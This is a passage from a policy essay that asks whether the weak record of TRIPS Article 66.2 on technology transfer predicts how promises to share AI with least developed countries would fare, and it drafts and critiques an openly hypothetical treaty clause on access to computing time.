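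Governments had meanwhile argued over similar questions at the WHO. The Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, commits countries to promote the transfer of technology for making vaccines, medicines and other health products needed in a pandemic. Developing countries wanted firm commitments, but several richer countries with large pharmaceutical industries insisted that transfer be voluntary. Some developing countries feared that the word "voluntary" would cast doubt on their right to license a patent without its owner's consent.

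The compromise in the Pandemic Agreement was that transfer should take place "as mutually agreed". A footnote defines this as willingly undertaken and on mutually agreed terms, and adds that the phrase does not affect countries' rights and obligations under other international agreements, which include TRIPS. Governments can still attach conditions to the research they fund or the products they buy, both of which the agreement mentions as possible ways to encourage transfer. Transfer under Article 66.2 has always depended on the consent of the company that holds the technology, though the article does not mention it. The Pandemic Agreement states this requirement, so a government that has tried to encourage a transfer can cite the wording when the company refuses.

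## How is this record used in debates on sharing AI, and does the comparison hold?

TRIPS appears in writing on how to share AI mainly as a model to follow. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, ends with a table that matches proposals for governing AI with experience from other fields. The table pairs the TRIPS provisions on technology transfer with a proposal for countries to share AI technology through controlled flows of computing power, algorithms, data and applications, so that developing countries can catch up quickly. The report doesn't name Article 66.2 or discuss how those provisions worked in practice.

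The same report does propose public reviews of whether countries keep their commitments on AI, including commitments to help poorer countries. It models these on the WTO's reviews of members' trade policies and the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections. Such reviews might have helped with Article 66.2, but the World Internet Conference doesn't connect them with technology transfer.

*Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023), a paper on how countries of the global south could influence AI governance, cites a different part of the treaty's history, the 2001 Doha Declaration on TRIPS and public health. It also describes the conditions WTO members attached to a later arrangement for supplying medicines to developing countries, including measures to stop anyone re-exporting the medicines to richer markets and advance notice of the exact drugs and quantities. An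 agreement on access to AI might need similar conditions to stop a recipient from passing on a powerful model.

Writers who are pessimistic about AI benefit sharing mostly draw on precedents other than Article 66.2. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) use health and space. They argue that developing countries provide genetic resources for research but usually don't get the resulting benefits, such as pandemic products. Most of these countries have also been left behind in space technology, despite the United Nations' call for space exploration to benefit everyone. *The Structural Exclusion of Global South from AI Governance*, an opinion piece in The Diplomatic Insight, comes closer to TRIPS when it says the global south has "learned this lesson before" in trade negotiations and intellectual property.

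Dennis and colleagues don't mention TRIPS. Their example of a broken promise is the UN target for rich countries to spend 0.7% of national income on aid, which only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded in 2023. Partly because of this history, they expect poorer countries to be sceptical of promises from frontier AI states and companies. They identify other obstacles: markets may spread AI without any promise, wider access may increase risks, rivalry may limit what states share, and powerful states may use sharing to coerce weaker ones.

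The warning that a promise to share AI could have the same result as Article 66.2 is therefore an inference from the trade literature. Moon suggested in 2008 that the article's record could help negotiators judge similar offers in other treaties, but she wasn't writing about AI. Whether the inference is sound depends on how similar the two cases are.

### Where the cases are alike

Governments that promise to share AI, like those bound by Article 66.2, are promising something that private companies hold. Wiaterek and Snoeij argue that the companies leading frontier AI development have little commercial reason to invest in poorer countries, where they expect low profits and regulatory risk. For example, a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month worldwide in January 2025, which Dennis and colleagues calculate was at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. A government could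 subsidise access, but a subsidy too small to change companies' behaviour would be no more effective than a weak incentive under Article 66.2.

Some proposals also involve a bargain like the one behind TRIPS. The essay *Sharing the AI Windfall* (Justen, 2024) discusses Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal. Under this proposal, a coalition of states, probably led by the United States, would regulate AI at home and agree not to spread dangerous capabilities. Its members would share AI's benefits with other states to "compensate for the burdens associated with regulation".

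In that bargain, a frontier AI state has good reason to offer benefits to a country that might otherwise build dangerous systems, or that makes a vital part of the supply chain, but much less reason to offer them to an LDC such as Malawi. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India could demand access on its own terms because it is such a large market, but few LDCs could do the same. So the poorest countries might end up with a vaguely worded clause because nobody needed their agreement very much, as perhaps happened with TRIPS.

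The benefit is also hard to measure in both cases. A government can count the accounts it has paid for, but that won't show whether a clinic made better diagnoses. Dennis and colleagues point out that computing power is of limited use without skilled people and data, and that about a third of the world's population lacks reliable internet access. In Sub-Saharan Africa, only 37% of people were online in 2023. A state could offer free access to a whole country and report it truthfully, even if most people there couldn't use it.

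### Where they differ

AI spreads more easily than most of the technology that Article 66.2 was meant to transfer. Anyone with a connection and a suitable computer can download an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the trained parameters. Dennis and colleagues wrote in 2025 that people in more than 150 countries had downloaded models such as Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), open-weight models are rapidly catching up with closed ones. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that people in developing regions can study and adapt these models as well as use them.

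That is a good reason not to predict from the record of Article 66.2 that little AI will reach poor countries, but it makes additionality even harder to establish. If use of AI in Senegal triples in the five years after a treaty, the signatories will be tempted to take credit, although most of the increase might have happened anyway. Dennis and colleagues describe a worse possibility, in which a frontier AI state restricts technology that the market would have spread, then offers to relax the restrictions in return for concessions. The offer would look generous if it were compared only with the situation the day before, when the restrictions were still in place.

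Access to AI is also easier to measure than technology transfer. In 2003 the European Communities said that the terms of each transfer were impossible to collect. Cloud providers, by contrast, have to know how much computing time each customer uses to bill them, so they have the figures, though they may not want to publish them.

However, a supplier that can meter access can usually withdraw it too. The technicians at Uganda's Bugoye plant would have kept their training even if Norway had lost interest in the project. A ministry that relies on a model running on a foreign company's servers could lose the service overnight, and Dennis and colleagues warn that a frontier AI state could threaten to cut off access to force a policy change. They also note that a country that plans around promised benefits could end up worse off than if nobody had promised them.

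The form of access affects how serious this problem is. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers two ways for a US-led partnership to share a frontier model among its members. Users could reach the model through a central service, or the partnership could transfer it to a licensed organisation in each country to serve local users. Inspectors would monitor the licensee to prevent it from copying the model or retraining it in dangerous ways. A local licensee would probably be harder to cut off than a foreign account. Open-weight models give the recipient the most secure access because nobody can recall a downloaded copy, which also makes them the hardest to control if they turn out to be dangerous.

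Security is the biggest difference between the two cases. Security concerns play little part in explanations for Article 66.2's weak results, but they give governments serious reasons not to share some AI systems. Dennis and colleagues mention the risk that people could use such systems to develop biological weapons. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) makes preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities one of its three pillars, alongside technology transfer and the redistribution of economic gains.

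Security need not rule out all access to a strong model. Dennis and colleagues suggest that developers could keep control of the model, limit how far users can alter its behaviour, and put stricter safeguards on the version they share. A treaty could go further and let approved institutions, such as biomedical laboratories, apply for a version with fewer restrictions. But outsiders would find it difficult to tell whether a government was refusing access because of a real danger or to protect a commercial lead. Security would therefore give governments a better excuse for refusing access than developed members have had for doing little under Article 66.2.

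Finally, a country can use a model without gaining a technological base. A farmer in Mozambique might get excellent advice from a chatbot without anyone in the country learning to build, alter or repair the system behind it. CircleID's *AI the squandered opportunity in India*, an opinion piece, criticises the text from India's AI summit for offering no concrete way for developing countries to build AI themselves. The piece says the text mentions neither technology transfer nor compulsory licensing, which would let others use a company's model without the company's consent.

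Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the promise. Dennis and colleagues think most people almost certainly won't need to develop their own systems to benefit from AI. If the aim is better health advice or higher crop yields, cheap access may be enough, and the promise doesn't have to meet the standard in Article 66.2. If the aim is for countries to depend less on foreign suppliers, cheap access could even increase their dependence.

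Building a technological base takes longer and may fail even when the partners are willing. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how Brazil worked with Mozambique, Ghana and Senegal to pass on techniques for tropical agriculture. Such partnerships between developing countries have transferred useful knowledge, but with uneven results. Success has often depended on sustained funding and on adapting the techniques to local conditions.

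On balance, the comparison is a poor guide to how much AI the poorest countries will end up using. It is much more useful for predicting how governments might behave if a treaty obliged them to "encourage" access and let them describe their own efforts, because that behavior depends on the treaty's wording and on who checks compliance, and very little on the technology.

### A hypothetical AI access clause

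Suppose negotiators want a clause on access to AI and start from Article 66.2. This is a made-up example, and so are its figures. Their first draft might read:

> Developed parties shall provide incentives to companies and institutions in their territories for the purpose of promoting and encouraging access to advanced AI systems in least developed countries, in order to enable them to create a sound and viable AI base.

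The word "developed" is a problem because WTO members choose that status for themselves, and China has long described itself there as a developing country. If the new treaty kept the word and let countries choose their own status, the clause could bind Iceland but not China, one of the two leading AI states.

A state that did sign could fill its first report without doing anything new. For example, a cloud company in its territory might offer $1,000 of free credit to start-ups anywhere in the world, and the government might already give the company a tax break for research. If three start-ups in Senegal had claimed the credit, the government could report the tax break as the incentive and the credits as the access. It could also report a two-day online workshop on AI and copyright for officials from fifty countries, nine of them LDCs.

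Such a report could also include real programmes. According to Dennis and colleagues, the US export credit agency approved nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help low- and middle-income countries buy American AI technology. This is a genuine incentive, but it covered a much larger group of countries than the LDCs and predates the clause. They also mention a $1 billion digital package for Kenya from Microsoft and G42, an Emirati technology company. Kenya isn't an LDC, but developed countries have included similar projects for non-LDCs in their Article 66.2 reports.

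None of these entries would be false, and a reader of the report still couldn't tell whether the clause had changed anything. A stricter draft might read:

> Each state in Annex A shall fund at least 10 million hours a year of computing time on current AI chips for public institutions in the countries in Annex B, in addition to its average yearly funding in 2024–2026. A board on which Annex B countries hold most of the votes shall allocate the time. An independent auditor shall publish the hours that each country received and used. A state that falls short shall pay the market price of the missing hours into a fund that the board controls.

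Annex A would name the United States and China, which avoids a dispute over which countries count as developed. The draft promises computing time because a university can use it to adapt an open-weight model or train a small one, which does more to build a technological base than a chatbot subscription would.

Ten million hours is about 1,140 chips running day and night for a year. At an assumed $3 an hour, it would cost each state $30 million. That is affordable, but governments that are happy to "encourage" access may not sign a commitment they have to pay for. The quantity of computing itself poses a fairly low security risk. Dennis and colleagues thought the computing for a single leading training run might cost as much as $1 billion by 2027, so nobody could build a frontier model with these hours. A recipient could still use a few of them to remove the safeguards from an open-weight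 model, a danger *Beyond the Binary* also raises. Cloud providers could screen for this, but recipients would lose some privacy.

The baseline would annoy the states that have been most generous. A state that already funds 8 million hours a year would have to fund 18 million, while one that funds none would have to fund only 10 million. Some generous states would refuse to sign unless the treaty gave them credit for past programmes, and each credit reduces new computing time. The baseline uses past years so that governments can't cut their programmes just before it is set. It poses no obvious security risk.

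Giving recipients control of the board would deter more states from signing. Frontier AI states may want to share AI to win allies, and they can't do that if somebody else chooses who benefits. They would also worry that the board might give time to a laboratory with links to a weapons programme. A veto on security grounds would address this worry, but a state could then veto everybody to save money. One solution is to let a state reject a particular institution but still owe the same number of hours to others on the list, so that refusing saves it no money.

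The auditor needs to know how many hours each country received and used, which doesn't require access to anyone's model or research. But companies would have to open some billing records, and the United States and China may dislike having outsiders inspect their cloud providers. If the auditor also had to check what recipients were doing with the time, security would improve, but recipients would have more reason to stay out. Dennis and colleagues note that this kind of monitoring can undermine the self-determination that sharing is supposed to promote.

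The payment for missing hours would probably lose the most signatures, because a state that broke its promise would owe money. Negotiators could instead release recipients from the safety rules they accepted in exchange for access whenever a frontier AI state falls short. More governments might sign if they didn't risk having to pay. But this could weaken security, since every missed delivery could leave more countries outside the rules. It would also put little pressure on a state that didn't much care whether LDCs followed them.
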